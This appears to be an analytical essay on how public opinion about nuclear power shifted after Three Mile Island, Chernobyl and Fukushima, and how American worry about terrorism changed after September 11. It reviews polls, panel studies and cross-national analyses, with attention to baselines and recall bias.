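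The figures on opposition to local reactors have the same problem. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* puts the share of Americans who opposed a nuclear plant in their neighbourhood at 45% in 1976, 60% in 1979 and 70% in May 1986. At least 5 points of the rise between 1976 and 1979 probably came before Three Mile Island, because Rosa's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2001) found that a majority already opposed local plants before the accident. This estimate is rough because Rosa's series combines surveys by different organisations.

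In 1976, 48% favoured building more reactors anywhere in the country and 31% opposed it, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. After Three Mile Island, opinion was fairly evenly divided. Opposition then grew strongly in the early 1980s, without a new accident of that size to explain it.

Rosa, who reviewed three decades of American polls with Riley Dunlap in 1994, has given two different accounts of how Chernobyl affected public opinion. In the 2001 article, Rosa says that Chernobyl turned an ambivalent public into one with a large majority against new plants. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, Rosa links much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe and says that Chernobyl had little effect.

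The second account fits the numbers better. Hohenemser and Renn report that American opposition rose only 6 points after Chernobyl, from 43%, not far above the 4 points that sampling error alone could produce. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by Bisconti Research, a polling firm that specialises in nuclear energy, describes a slight drop in support that had reversed by the autumn. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl Ten Years On* (1995) claims that the accident "completely changed the public's perception of nuclear risk", but that is hard to reconcile with these American polls.

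Chernobyl therefore probably moved American opinion in the same direction as Three Mile Island, but by less. Americans may have cared less about a distant Soviet reactor, although Renn reports that about 70% thought a similar accident could happen in the United States. Alternatively, the people easiest to persuade may already have changed their minds by then.

How far Americans' attitudes toward nuclear power later recovered depends on the survey question. The 1994 figures come from Yamamoto's *What Factors Determine Public Acceptance for Nuclear Power Stations* (2021), and the 1999 figures come from Rosa.

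| Year | Question | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Building more nuclear plants | 48% | 31% |
| 1994 | Nuclear power in general | 57% | 37% |
| 1999 | Building more nuclear plants | 26% | 60% |
| 1999 | Nuclear power as a way to reduce pollution that causes climate change | 42% | 55% |

The two poll results on building more plants suggest that Americans had not got over both accidents, though the 1994 poll alone could give the impression that they had. People can accept existing reactors and still not want new ones, so a question about nuclear power in general is a poor test of whether an accident's effect has gone.

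Chernobyl may also have changed how Americans imagined a reactor accident. In *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, McDaniels (1988) surveyed 22 mid-career graduate students in Pittsburgh a few weeks before the accident and 19 similar students a month after it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average dread of nuclear power rose from 5.36 to 5.84, but the rating for how certain a mishap was to be fatal fell from 5.52 to 4.84. News reports had confirmed few deaths by then. The groups were too small for firm conclusions, but the result fits the idea that dread doesn't depend closely on the number of deaths.

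### The same Dutch people, before and after

Each American poll used a new sample. A Dutch panel survey, reported in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (Verplanken, 1989), followed the same people over time. It happened to have a baseline from two months before Chernobyl, and its follow-ups came one month, six months and 19 months after the accident.

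Attitudes toward nuclear power were more hostile one month after Chernobyl and had partly recovered after six months. But at the end of 1987, the same people were more antinuclear than in any earlier interview. Interviews that ended at six months would have shown only a rise in hostility followed by a partial decline.

After the Chernobyl accident, people thought a catastrophe at a Dutch nuclear plant was far more likely than they had before, and their estimates kept rising through the end of 1987. At first they did not doubt the benefits of nuclear power, but they gradually began to.

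The usual reasons for fading concern, including forgetting and 19 months without another catastrophe, should have lowered the estimates. One possible explanation is that the political argument continued. The Dutch parliament had suspended a decision on where to put two new reactors until experts had analysed Chernobyl, so people kept hearing about reactor safety. Repeated interviews may also have made panel members think about the subject more than other people did.

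Verplanken found only a weak relationship between how much people said their attitudes had changed and how much they had actually changed. This casts doubt on polls that ask people directly how an event affected their views. After Three Mile Island, for example, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and the same share said it had not affected their opinion. Those answers may be a better measure of what people thought of the accident than of whether they changed their minds.

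Midden and Verplanken (1990), in *The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl*, interviewed a second Dutch panel of 286 people five times between December 1986 and October 1988. Individuals' attitudes changed considerably more than the sample average did. Supporters of nuclear power had less stable attitudes than opponents and were more torn between its risks and benefits. Some of the movement was probably due to careless answers. The panel also had no measurement from before the accident.

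### Fallout, official advice and undecided people

Chernobyl exposed countries to very different amounts of radiation, so researchers could compare them. Hohenemser and Renn collected polls from 11 countries and estimates of the average radiation dose a person would receive over 50 years. The table shows five of the countries.

| Country | Average dose (millisieverts) | Initial rise in opposition |
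|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.004 | 6 points |
| France | 0.22 | 12 points |
| Greece | 0.48 | about 30 points |
| Finland | 0.83 | about 30 points |
| Yugoslavia | 3.5 | 36 points |

The correlation between dose and the initial rise in opposition was 0.82. A year later, opposition was still above its old level in every country, and on average about half of the rise remained. The correlation was then 0.79. Hohenemser and Renn conclude that most citizens had judged the danger fairly accurately.

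About ten data points are weak support for that conclusion. With so few countries, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.82 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.96. Governments in the more contaminated countries also took stronger protective action, and Hohenemser and Renn accept that this action may itself have frightened people. Closing a playground, for example, could worry parents who had no measurement of the radiation there.

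Evidence is mixed on whether people in the parts of a country more contaminated by Chernobyl reacted more strongly. In Sweden, residents of the most contaminated of three regions surveyed in 1986 were worried about radiation injury twice as often as people in the other two. In West Germany, Renn found that people who most needed to change their diet were no more likely to do so than people who had no need to. Many Germans in clean areas were extremely worried, while officials had not adequately warned some people in contaminated areas.

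Official advice was certainly confusing. Shops in Switzerland and France sold milk that Germany would have banned, and German states disagreed with each other about the limit. Renn argues that people took out some of their anger about this on nuclear power. But distrust of the government can't explain the differences between countries by itself. In France, 63% of people thought the authorities weren't telling the truth, and opposition still rose much less than in Finland or Greece. About 60% of West Germans found their government at least partly trustworthy, and support for nuclear power there fell from 52% to 29%. (The 52% is from 1982, so some of that fall may have come before the accident.)

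In *Public responses to the Chernobyl accident*, Renn (1990) concludes that the accident's effect on attitudes was larger and lasted longer where there was more fallout and where more people had been undecided beforehand. The share of undecided people would help explain why Greece reacted about as strongly as Finland despite receiving less fallout. Up to 30% of people in Greece and Yugoslavia had answered "don't know" before the accident, compared with under 5% in Finland, West Germany, Britain and the United States.

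The explanation is that undecided people who turn against nuclear power after an accident are forming their first opinion and tend to keep it. Supporters who waver may return to their old opinion if the accident comes to seem less serious or seems unlikely to happen in their own country. The same pattern had appeared after Three Mile Island. Opposition rose only briefly in West Germany, France and Britain, where most people already had a view, but scepticism lasted in Spain and Italy, where many did not.

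European support for nuclear power recovered quickly even though Europeans had paid attention to Three Mile Island. *The Accident Heard Around the World*, published in Resources, reports that 97% of the French had heard of the accident and only 13% thought France was immune from a similar one.

### Distant publics and exposed people

Most of the people in these polls faced very little danger from Chernobyl, and many knew it. In a West German survey of 1,965 people, only 15% were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, yet more than 70% wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy.

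Berger (2010), in *The Chernobyl Disaster, Concern about the Environment, and Life Satisfaction*, found a similar split using the unexpected-event design. The accident happened during interviews for a large German household panel. People interviewed afterwards were more concerned about the environment than those interviewed before, but no less satisfied with their lives.

Adults in the Gomel region of Belarus, near the reactor, reported more health problems and psychological distress than people in a comparable unexposed region, according to *Perception of risk and subjective health among victims of the Chernobyl disaster*. The researchers think that perceived risk and a lack of control explain part of the difference. That is plausible, but feeling ill may also make people more inclined to think that radiation is dangerous.

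Danzer and Danzer (2016), in *The Long-Run Consequences of Chernobyl*, found that more exposed Ukrainians still had lower life satisfaction and poorer mental health about two decades after the accident. This doesn't necessarily mean that their fear lasted that long, because many also lost their homes or work and spent years dealing with the authorities about compensation. A half-life of concern estimated from polls in Paris or Chicago is a poor guide to how long such people suffer.

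### Recovery after five years and the rival explanations

The best evidence on longer-term recovery comes from Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, which included the same question about nuclear power nine times between 1978 and 1996. Franchino (2012), in *The social bases to nuclear energy policies in Europe*, found that the share of respondents who called the risks unacceptable rose after both accidents. Five years after Chernobyl, the share had returned to its earlier level in some countries but was still higher in others.

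The evidence does not establish a single recovery time, even where there are one-year figures. In Yugoslavia, opposition was 36 points above its baseline three months after Chernobyl and 24 points above it after a year. This is consistent with a wholly temporary rise with a half-life of about 15 months, but also with a lasting shift of 24 points if opposition had already levelled off.

Fallout doesn't seem to explain long-term concern very well either. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (Sjöberg, 1996) reports that Spaniards were more worried about radiation than Swedes ten years after the accident, although Spain had received almost no fallout.

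Japan is the clearest case of a public whose attitudes seem to have changed little. The share of Japanese who wanted to reduce or abolish nuclear power stayed between 20% and 30% for about three decades before 2011, according to *Public Opinion on Nuclear Power Generation Measured in Continuous Polls* (Kitada, 2013). That range leaves room for a brief rise of a few points after Chernobyl, but not for a large, lasting shift. Japan was far from Chernobyl and received little fallout, so its reaction doesn't show how a country would respond to an accident of its own.

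Government decisions also complicate the comparison. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, while France kept opening new ones, so Italians and French people asked about nuclear power in 1991 were judging different policies.

Energy prices also make it hard to compare the two accidents. Renn reports that within a year of Three Mile Island, West German support for nuclear power was higher than before the accident, and attributes this to the Iranian crisis of 1979, which threatened oil supplies. Oil prices had just collapsed when the Chernobyl accident happened in 1986, so Europeans had much less reason to want reactors than in 1979. Cheap oil may therefore have slowed the recovery of support for nuclear power after Chernobyl. But Americans also went through the 1979 oil crisis, and they stayed critical of nuclear power.

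## Why the Fukushima accident moved some countries and not others

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's east coast and cut off the backup power its reactors needed. Reactor cores melted, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. By then, pollsters were working in many more countries than at the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, so researchers could compare how people in different countries reacted to the same accident. Support for nuclear power collapsed in Japan, fell sharply in several other Asian countries and hardly changed in Britain.

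### Japan and Britain

Before the accident, the Japanese and British governments both planned to build reactors to help cut carbon emissions. Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, compared national surveys from the two countries. The share of Japanese people who agreed that existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% in January 2007 to 9% in July 2011, four months after the accident. The share who would support new plants if they were safer fell from 41% to 30%, and the share who would accept them to help tackle climate change fell from just over 30% to just over 20%.

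In Britain, more than half of respondents would accept new nuclear plants for that reason, both before and after the accident. The British surveys also asked what the country should do about its plants.

| Preferred policy in Britain | 2005 | 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build more plants than now | 9% | 17% | 23% |
| Replace old plants with new ones | 34% | 29% | 21% |
| Use existing plants but don't replace them | 34% | 33% | 21% |
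| Shut all plants now | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Don't know, or none of these | 7% | 7% | 14% |

In every survey, between 43% and 46% of respondents wanted at least to replace the old plants (the sum of the first two rows). But the first two surveys were face to face and the third was online, which may be why the share with no answer doubled. The third also took place more than five months after the accident, so Britons could have turned against nuclear power in the spring and changed back by August. Poortinga and Aoyagi refer to a "rebound" in British support. Attitudes toward nuclear power had also been softening before 2011, and that trend could hide a small negative effect of the accident.

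The Japanese comparison has a different weakness, an old baseline. In July 2007, six months after the first survey, an earthquake caused a leak of radioactive water at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, so some of the fall in trust could date from then. *Periodical Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, by Shinoda, Tsuchida and Kimura, provides a way to check. It reports a survey that asked 500 people living within 30 kilometres of Tokyo Station the same questions in each round. The table combines the two answers on the same side of each five-point scale.

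| Tokyo area | May 2007 | Dec 2008 | Jan 2011 | Jan 2012 | Jan 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour using nuclear power | 43% | 42% | 44% | 21% | 23% |
| Favour stopping | 17% | 16% | 14% | 49% | 50% |
| Think it is useful | 59% | 55% | 62% | 41% | 42% |
| Feel anxious about its safety | 53% | 49% | 50% | 71% | 74% |
| Are interested in the subject | 42% | 38% | 38% | 65% | 72% |

The 2007 earthquake had no visible effect on these answers, so Fukushima probably caused most of the change, at least around Tokyo. The change also lasted. Between January 2012 and January 2013, anxiety rose by 3 points, which is within sampling error of no change. If the 21-point rise in anxiety had been wholly temporary, with a half-life of one year, about 10 points of it would have disappeared in that time. Interest in the subject also grew, although Downs's issue-attention cycle would lead us to expect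 boredom.

Poortinga and Aoyagi suggest that the British reacted differently because they blamed the earthquake and tsunami, which seemed unlikely to strike Britain, and because the lack of deaths from radiation reassured some of them. After Chernobyl, people's attitudes had similarly depended on whether they blamed that reactor and its operators or nuclear technology in general. Two independent Japanese investigations concluded that Fukushima was a man-made disaster, because the operator and regulators had failed to meet basic safety requirements. That finding is more relevant to other countries than a tsunami is, but Poortinga and Aoyagi think it hadn't reached the British public. Their surveys didn't ask people what had caused the accident, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

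### Three answers from two sets of polls

To find out which differences between countries affected their response to the Fukushima accident, researchers used a survey that the polling network WIN-Gallup International conducted in 47 countries between March 21 and April 10, 2011. It asked people whether they favoured nuclear power and whether they had favoured it before the earthquake.

*Effect of the Fukushima nuclear disaster on global public acceptance* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2013) used the answers from 42 countries and explained the differences largely by national characteristics. Support fell more in countries that were farther from Fukushima or had a less free press, and less where nuclear power supplied a larger share of the electricity. The effect of distance was surprising because people farther away had less to fear from the radiation. One explanation was that information becomes less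 complete as it travels, which can make people more afraid.

Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) reanalysed the same survey in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* and got different results. Their sample had 23,331 people in 41 countries. They left out Japan, because it had experienced the accident directly, and Morocco, where support for nuclear power had apparently risen by 20%. Among the remaining respondents, support fell from 51% to 46.5%. National results ranged from no change in Spain to a 19% fall in Iraq.

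Latré and colleagues used multilevel models, which account for people being grouped by country. Everyone in a country has the same value for press freedom, so a survey of 23,331 people in 41 countries contains only 41 observations of it. If the models left out this grouping, chance differences between countries would look like firm findings.

A standard formula shows how large the problem can be. If each country has *m* respondents and the correlation between two people's answers within a country is *r*, the sample is worth

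total respondents ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. Here *m* averages 569, and Latré and colleagues estimated *r* at 0.21 for support for nuclear power. That makes 23,331 people worth about 190 for judging the effect of a national characteristic on the level of support. Changes in support may be less alike within countries than levels are, so the loss could be smaller in this case. It was unclear to Latré and colleagues how the earlier study had dealt with the grouping.

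In the new models, neither press freedom nor the share of nuclear electricity had a clear effect by itself. Distance did, but in the opposite direction from the earlier result, since support fell more in countries close to Japan. To see the size of the effect, take a person with an even chance of supporting nuclear power before the accident. The model lowers that chance to about 18% in China, 31% in Finland and 41% in Brazil. (The average fall was much smaller because most people were nowhere near evenly balanced.)

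Even this result depended on China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. When Latré and colleagues removed them from the analysis, distance no longer had a significant effect. Japan's neighbours reacted strongly, but beyond them distance explained little.

Japan's neighbours had good reason to react, because they would have been more exposed to radiation if engineers had lost control of the damaged reactors. Several were also building or planning their own reactors, often in places at risk from earthquakes or tsunamis, so the accident was better evidence about their plants than about British ones. In May 2011, the polling company Ipsos MORI asked opponents of nuclear power in 24 countries whether the accident had led them to that view. In South Korea 66% said it had, compared with 16% in Poland and 10% in Sweden, according to NucNet's *Public opinion influenced by Fukushima Daiichi says global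 survey*.

Support also fell more in countries that were building reactors at the time. Latré and colleagues took construction as a sign that nuclear power was already a prominent issue. But the effect disappeared when they excluded China and Russia, and also when they used all four answers, from strongly in favour to strongly opposed, instead of two. The idea that prominence made support fall further is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak.

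The third answer comes from polls taken before and after the accident, so it doesn't rely on memory. *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018) used these polls and found no significant effect of distance across 28 countries.

| National characteristic | Kim, Kim and Kim | Latré and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
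|---|---|---|---|
| Farther from Fukushima | Larger fall | Smaller fall, because of Japan's neighbours | No clear effect |
| More nuclear electricity | Smaller fall | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Less free press | Larger fall | No clear effect alone | Smaller fall |

The three studies don't agree on any of the characteristics in the table, partly because their samples differ. Bauer and colleagues had no data from China, Vietnam or Hong Kong, so they could hardly have found the effect that came from those places. They also estimated nine effects from 28 countries, which left them little information about each. None of these characteristics is much help to a policymaker trying to predict how a country will react to the next accident.

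### Asking people what they used to think

The baseline in the first two studies is what people remembered, or claimed to remember, about their opinion a few weeks earlier, a weakness that no statistical model can fix. Few countries had a recent, comparable poll, so studies on that scale had no better baseline to use.

People can misremember their earlier views, which makes a change in opinion look smaller or larger than it was. Suppose 60 people out of 100 supported nuclear power and 12 of them turned against it after the accident. If 4 of the 12 now say they were always opposed, the survey records a fall of 8 points instead of 12. Research on recall usually finds errors that understate change, but mostly over periods of years. Latré and colleagues expected the Fukushima survey to overstate it because of the question order. Interviewers asked for people's current view, then whether they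 had heard about the earthquake and the nuclear accident, and then for their earlier view. Someone with no firm opinion could easily infer that the accident had changed their view.

Bauer and colleagues agree that people overestimated how much their views had changed, but the overall figures don't support this. Recalled support for nuclear power fell by 4.5 points across 41 countries. In the polls that Bauer and colleagues collected from 23 countries, the accident lowered support among people with an opinion by 9 or 10 points. The comparison can't prove that people underestimated the change either, because the two sets of countries differed and many of the polls came later, when people had heard more about the accident. The Dutch panel after Chernobyl is a better reason to distrust recall, because its members judged their own changes of attitude poorly.

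In old polls, a change of question can look like a change of opinion. The database that Bauer and colleagues used has one score per country and year, and that score might come from a question about nuclear power in general, a local plant or new construction. In Lithuania, supporters went from outnumbering opponents by 19 points to trailing them by 80. A change of question or polling organisation seems more likely to explain at least part of that 99-point swing, though all of it could be real.

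### Whether countries react from memory

Bauer and colleagues argue that people respond to a distant accident by drawing on ideas formed over decades of national debate about nuclear power. In their view, whether a society has come to see reactors as progress or as a threat matters more than its distance from the accident or the number of reactors it has.

Countries that reacted strongly to Chernobyl also tended to react strongly to Fukushima. The correlation was 0.84, but data existed for only 11 countries, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.96. Italy had the largest fall in support for nuclear power after both accidents. Finland had one of the smallest after Fukushima, at 7 points.

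A country could react the same way to two accidents even if its people had forgotten the first. An unusually large share of undecided people, a strong antinuclear movement or newspapers that tend to run dramatic stories could each cause a large fall in support for nuclear power both times. Reactions to Three Mile Island didn't predict reactions to Fukushima. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to fading memory, which may be right, but their comparison covered only 10 countries.

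Bauer and colleagues also tested whether rising support for nuclear power between 1996 and 2010, when governments began to present reactors as a response to climate change, affected the later fall. Countries where support had risen had slightly smaller falls in the largest set of countries, but much larger falls in a set of 23. Bauer and colleagues interpret the second result as disappointment after high hopes, but the relationship is poor evidence for any interpretation because it reverses when the sample changes.

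The level of support before the accident may matter more than either factor. A country where nearly everyone supports nuclear power has many people who can change sides. Latré and colleagues report that 84% of people in China and 87% in South Korea were in favour before the accident. Support fell by an average of 42 points in Bulgaria, Hungary, Lithuania and Romania, where it had been unusually high, and by about 19 points in a group of 18 other countries with middling support. In Greece, where few people had supported nuclear power, it fell by only 11.5 points.

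### Swiss opinion over three years

Switzerland has better evidence than most countries on how individuals' views changed, because two researchers happened to be running a study there when the accident occurred. *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (Visschers and Siegrist, 2013) reports surveys of 790 people five months before the accident and again directly after it. *Acceptance of nuclear power* (Siegrist and Visschers, 2013) adds a third survey, from October 2011, and covers the 463 people who answered all three by post. The accident made people less willing to accept nuclear power.

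The Fukushima accident apparently gave people a worse view of nuclear power, but it did not seem to change how they formed that view. Both before and after the accident, people who trusted the operators saw more benefits and fewer risks, and people who saw more benefits were more accepting of nuclear power. Support could therefore return if people come to see larger benefits, even if they still remember the accident.

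Support for nuclear power was already precarious in Switzerland. A month before the accident, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Bern had backed a new plant in a referendum. A yearly survey of about 700 people measured worry about radioactive contamination on a scale from 1 to 10. The average stayed between 4.9 and 5.3 from 2003 to 2010, then rose from 5.1 in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011. That rise was small for a ten-point scale, but larger than the whole range of the previous eight years.

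*Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2016) tracked Swiss opinion over the following years using separate samples of 657 to 1,013 people.

| Average answer in Switzerland | March 2012 | March 2013 | May–June 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to nuclear power (1 to 4) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Benefits justify the risks (1 to 5) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
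| Worry about a Swiss accident (1 to 5) | 2.7 | not asked | 2.6 |

Opposition fell by a small but statistically significant amount between 2013 and 2014, about a ninth of a standard deviation. The fall in worry was too small to distinguish from chance. If Swiss opinion was returning to its old level, the return was very slow. However, the series starts a year after the accident, so it would not show any rapid recovery in the first months.

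News coverage recovered sooner than opinion. Less than a year after the accident, Swiss newspapers were writing about the benefits of nuclear power about as often as before, though they still covered its dangers heavily. Kristiansen and colleagues found only one lasting link between people's opinions and the media they used. Frequent viewers of local television were slightly more opposed to nuclear power. This link was far weaker than the one between opposition and the belief that the risks outweighed the benefits, and it may exist because local television attracts a particular kind of viewer.

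Swiss news coverage became more balanced within a year, but two years later opinion had barely changed. This does not fit well with the theory that concern fades when the news turns to other subjects.

### What recovered in China and elsewhere

Opinion recovered faster in many other countries. NS Energy reports that in a later Ipsos MORI poll, support for nuclear power had risen in 21 of 24 countries since just after the accident. The United States had the largest gain, a net 36 points, with 66% of Americans now in favour. Support fell further in three countries, by 6 points in Spain, 8 in Poland and 10 in Japan. These changes are measured from the low point of spring 2011, so they don't show whether support returned to its level before the accident.

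A Chinese study did have a baseline, because researchers had surveyed people near the Tianwan nuclear plant, on the coast north of Shanghai, before Fukushima as well as after it. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* (2018) adds a third survey from three years after the accident. Acceptance had partly recovered, as had people's views of the risks, the benefits and the trustworthiness of those in charge. But people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident.

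The groups whose acceptance had fallen furthest also recovered the most. Some of that recovery may be an artefact of sampling. If one survey happens to include unusually frightened members of a group, the group's acceptance will appear to fall sharply and then recover when the next survey draws a more typical sample.

People also said how often they would tolerate nuclear events of different severity. Between the second and third surveys, their tolerance of anomalies, the mildest kind, hardly changed. Their tolerance of incidents and serious incidents fell substantially, even though they became more willing to accept nuclear power over the same three years.

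These two changes are compatible, because somebody who has decided that the country needs reactors has more reason to insist that they be safe. The distinction is important for studying demand for protection. A poll that asked only whether people favoured nuclear power would have recorded fading concern. The question about incidents is closer to support for preparedness, and on that measure the public became stricter after the initial shock had passed. One study around one plant is not much evidence for a general rule, but Americans similarly continued to support security measures after their worry about terrorism had fallen.

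### Fading fear or the need for electricity

Support for nuclear power can return because people are less afraid or because they want the electricity more. Only the first is a decline in concern, and a single survey question about support can't show which one happened.

Japan was a partial test of the second explanation. After the accident, it closed or suspended all its reactors, imported more oil and gas, and had no nuclear electricity for part of 2012. If shortages make people want reactors, support should have risen that year. Support in the Tokyo area rose from 21% to 23%, which could easily be chance, and the share who thought nuclear power useful rose by only 1 point. Some people may have concluded from 2012 that the country could manage without reactors.

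The accident also changed how people saw the benefits. In the Tokyo surveys, the share who found nuclear power useful fell by 21 points between January 2011 and January 2012, as much as anxiety rose. Japan's need for electricity hadn't fallen by a similar proportion, so answers about usefulness aren't a reliable measure of energy needs. People who turn against a technology often see less benefit in it as well as more risk. People had also become more pessimistic about energy in general. Poortinga and Aoyagi found that fewer Japanese people in 2011 than in 2007 expected any of eight energy sources, including wind and solar power, to contribute substantially to a secure supply.

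Fear eventually began to fade in Japan, but slowly. *Risk Perceptions and Amplification Effects over Time* reports surveys in which about two-thirds of people were concerned or very concerned about nuclear safety in 2013, and more than half still were in 2016, five years after the accident. This was true both in the Tohoku region around the plant and in the rest of the country.

The same surveys also measured concern for the environment. Outside Tohoku, the share of respondents who were concerned or very concerned rose from 32% in 2010 to 56% in 2013, then fell to 47% in 2016. About three-fifths of the measured rise remained five years after the accident. Environmental concern covers much more than reactors, and other events between 2010 and 2013 could have raised it, but this is one of the few Japanese measures with both a baseline from before the accident and a reading so long after it.

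The Swiss surveys allow a rough comparison of how much each explanation contributed. In 2014, each extra point of worry about an accident went with 0.25 points more opposition to nuclear power, and each extra point of belief that its benefits justified the risks went with 0.27 points less. Between 2012 and 2014, worry fell by 0.1 and belief in the benefits rose by 0.1. Multiplying these changes by the coefficients gives a fall in opposition of about 0.025 points from each, so neither explanation dominates. The changes are so small that rounding in the averages could easily alter this result. Respondents also had to weigh the benefits against the risks when answering the question about benefits, so some of the change attributed to benefits may reflect fading fear.

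## Why fear of terrorism settled above its old level after September 11

After September 11, Americans' worry about terrorism fell quickly for a few weeks and then mostly leveled off. Gallup has asked about it about fifty times since 1995, far more often than pollsters repeated their questions after any reactor accident. That is often enough to roughly estimate both the half-life of the rise in worry and the size of the lasting shift.

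Gallup (2026) lists every reading. The table gives a selection, again combining the "very" and "somewhat" worried.

| Date of poll | Worried | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| April 21–23, 1995 | 42% | Oklahoma City bombing |
| April 7–9, 2000 | 24% | |
| September 11, 2001 | 58% | The attacks, that day |
| October 5–6, 2001 | 59% | |
| November 26–27, 2001 | 35% | |
| January 2–5, 2004 | 28% | Capture of Saddam Hussein |
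| July 22–24, 2005 | 47% | London bombings |
| August 11–14, 2011 | 36% | Death of Osama bin Laden in May |
| December 8–9, 2015 | 51% | Attacks in Paris and San Bernardino |
| August 2–17, 2021 | 36% | |
| August 3–24, 2026 | 37% | |

### A half-life of days or weeks

The 38 readings since the start of 2002 average 40%, a reasonable estimate of where worry settled. With April 2000 as the baseline, the initial rise was 35 points (59 − 24) and the lasting shift was 16 points, a little under half of it. The other 19 points were temporary. By October 19–21, about two weeks after the peak, worry was down to 43%, so only 3 of those points remained:

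h = 14.5 days × ln 2 / ln(19/3) ≈ 5 days

This half-life estimate is probably too short. If worry first settled at 35%, its level in late November 2001 and again in February 2002, the reading of 39% in early November gives a half-life of 11 days. Counting from September 11 instead of from October gives two to three weeks. Worry also fell to 49% in late September, then rose again just as the first anthrax case became public and the United States was about to bomb Afghanistan, so no single curve fits these weeks well. But all of these half-lives are far shorter than the roughly four years for flood insurance.

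Gallup changed its question slightly while fear was declining. Until late October 2001 it asked about becoming a victim of "a terrorist attack", and from November it asked about "terrorism". Most of the decline came before the change, so the new wording can't explain it. The April 2000 poll used the same wording as the polls since November 2001, so the change doesn't explain the lasting increase either.

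### How the baseline changes the answer

The lasting shift of 16 points depends on treating April 2000 as normal.

| Baseline | Level | Initial rise | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | 24% | 35 points | 16 points |
| Average of the five readings from 1995 to 2000 | 34% | 25 points | 6 points |
| April 1995 | 42% | 17 points | −2 points |

The 1995 reading is a poor baseline because Gallup took it two days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, and asked about an attack "similar to the bombing". It measures the peak of worry after another disaster, so comparing later readings with it suggests that September 11 had no lasting effect on worry. The average of the five readings has the same problem to a lesser degree, because Gallup took one in July 1996, three days after TWA Flight 800 exploded and while many people suspected a bomb, and another in August 1998, on the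 day the United States fired missiles at suspected terrorist sites in Afghanistan and Sudan.

April 2000 is a better baseline because nothing much had happened, but the figure comes from a single poll of about 500 people. A lasting shift of ten points or more seems likely to me, though the data don't allow much more precision.

The 1995 reading is more useful as the start of a comparison, which holds whatever the right baseline is. Worry fell 18 points in the five years after the Oklahoma City bombing, but it didn't fall at all over a similar period after November 2001, and in August 2006 it stood at 45%.

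Salience fell more slowly than worry at first but kept falling, from 46% in October 2001 to below 10% by November 2006 and 1% by June 2009. Yet many people still say terrorism worries them when a pollster asks about it directly. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 40% said they worried a great deal about another attack on American soil, compared with 60% for the economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Twenty-five years later, polls show what Sept. 11 changed* (2026).

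### What kept worry from falling further

John Mueller and Mark Stewart gathered poll trends on terrorism up to 2016 for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and asked why fear had lasted. They considered several explanations, some of which can be tested against Gallup's poll series.

Later attacks don't seem to explain why worry stayed above its old level, because their effects were too brief. Worry rose from 38% to 47% after the London bombings of July 2005 but had fallen to 41% by December. With a half-life of three weeks, a 9-point rise shrinks to less than 1 point in ten weeks. If occasional attacks were the cause, worry should have returned to its old level between them. Instead it was 38% in September 2008 and 36% in August 2021, and neither reading followed a large attack. Even an attack in the United States didn't always produce a clear rise. Nine days after the Boston Marathon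 bombing of April 2013, worry was 40%, only 4 points above the previous reading, from 2011.

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had a longer effect. The share of Americans who were worried was already 49% in June 2015, before the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, and was still 46% in 2019. The group's rise can explain why worry was high in those years, but not why the share was around 40% before most Americans had heard of the group.

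Official warnings explain the lasting fear less well. The government kept its colour-coded terrorism alert at orange from February 7 to February 27, 2003, but Gallup found that the share of people who were worried fell from 48% on February 7–9 to 36% on February 17–19. The lowest reading since the attacks, 28%, came during another orange alert, in January 2004. Mueller and Stewart add that officials now rarely predict an imminent large attack, as they often did in the first years, and that worry hasn't fallen as a result. Reassurance from President Obama, who said in early 2015 that terrorism did not threaten the country's existence, didn't work either. A year later, 77% of people who had been following news about the Islamic State called it a serious threat to the country's existence.

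News coverage of terrorism also declined over most of the period while worry stayed level. Mueller and Stewart compare this with fear of domestic communists. About 40% of Americans saw them as a great or very great danger in 1954, and 30% still did in the mid-1970s, when press attention had dropped to nothing. Coverage may have created the fear, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary to sustain it.

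Mueller and Stewart prefer the explanation that Americans saw Islamist terrorism as part of a large, hidden and hostile foreign conspiracy. In the 1970s, the United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year, mostly bombings, which killed 72 people over the decade and caused no comparable anxiety. The Oklahoma City bomber was also a domestic terrorist, and worry faded after his attack. However, police caught him within hours, while al-Qaeda's leaders remained free for years, so we can't tell from this comparison whether people stay frightened of foreign enemies or of any enemies who are still at large.

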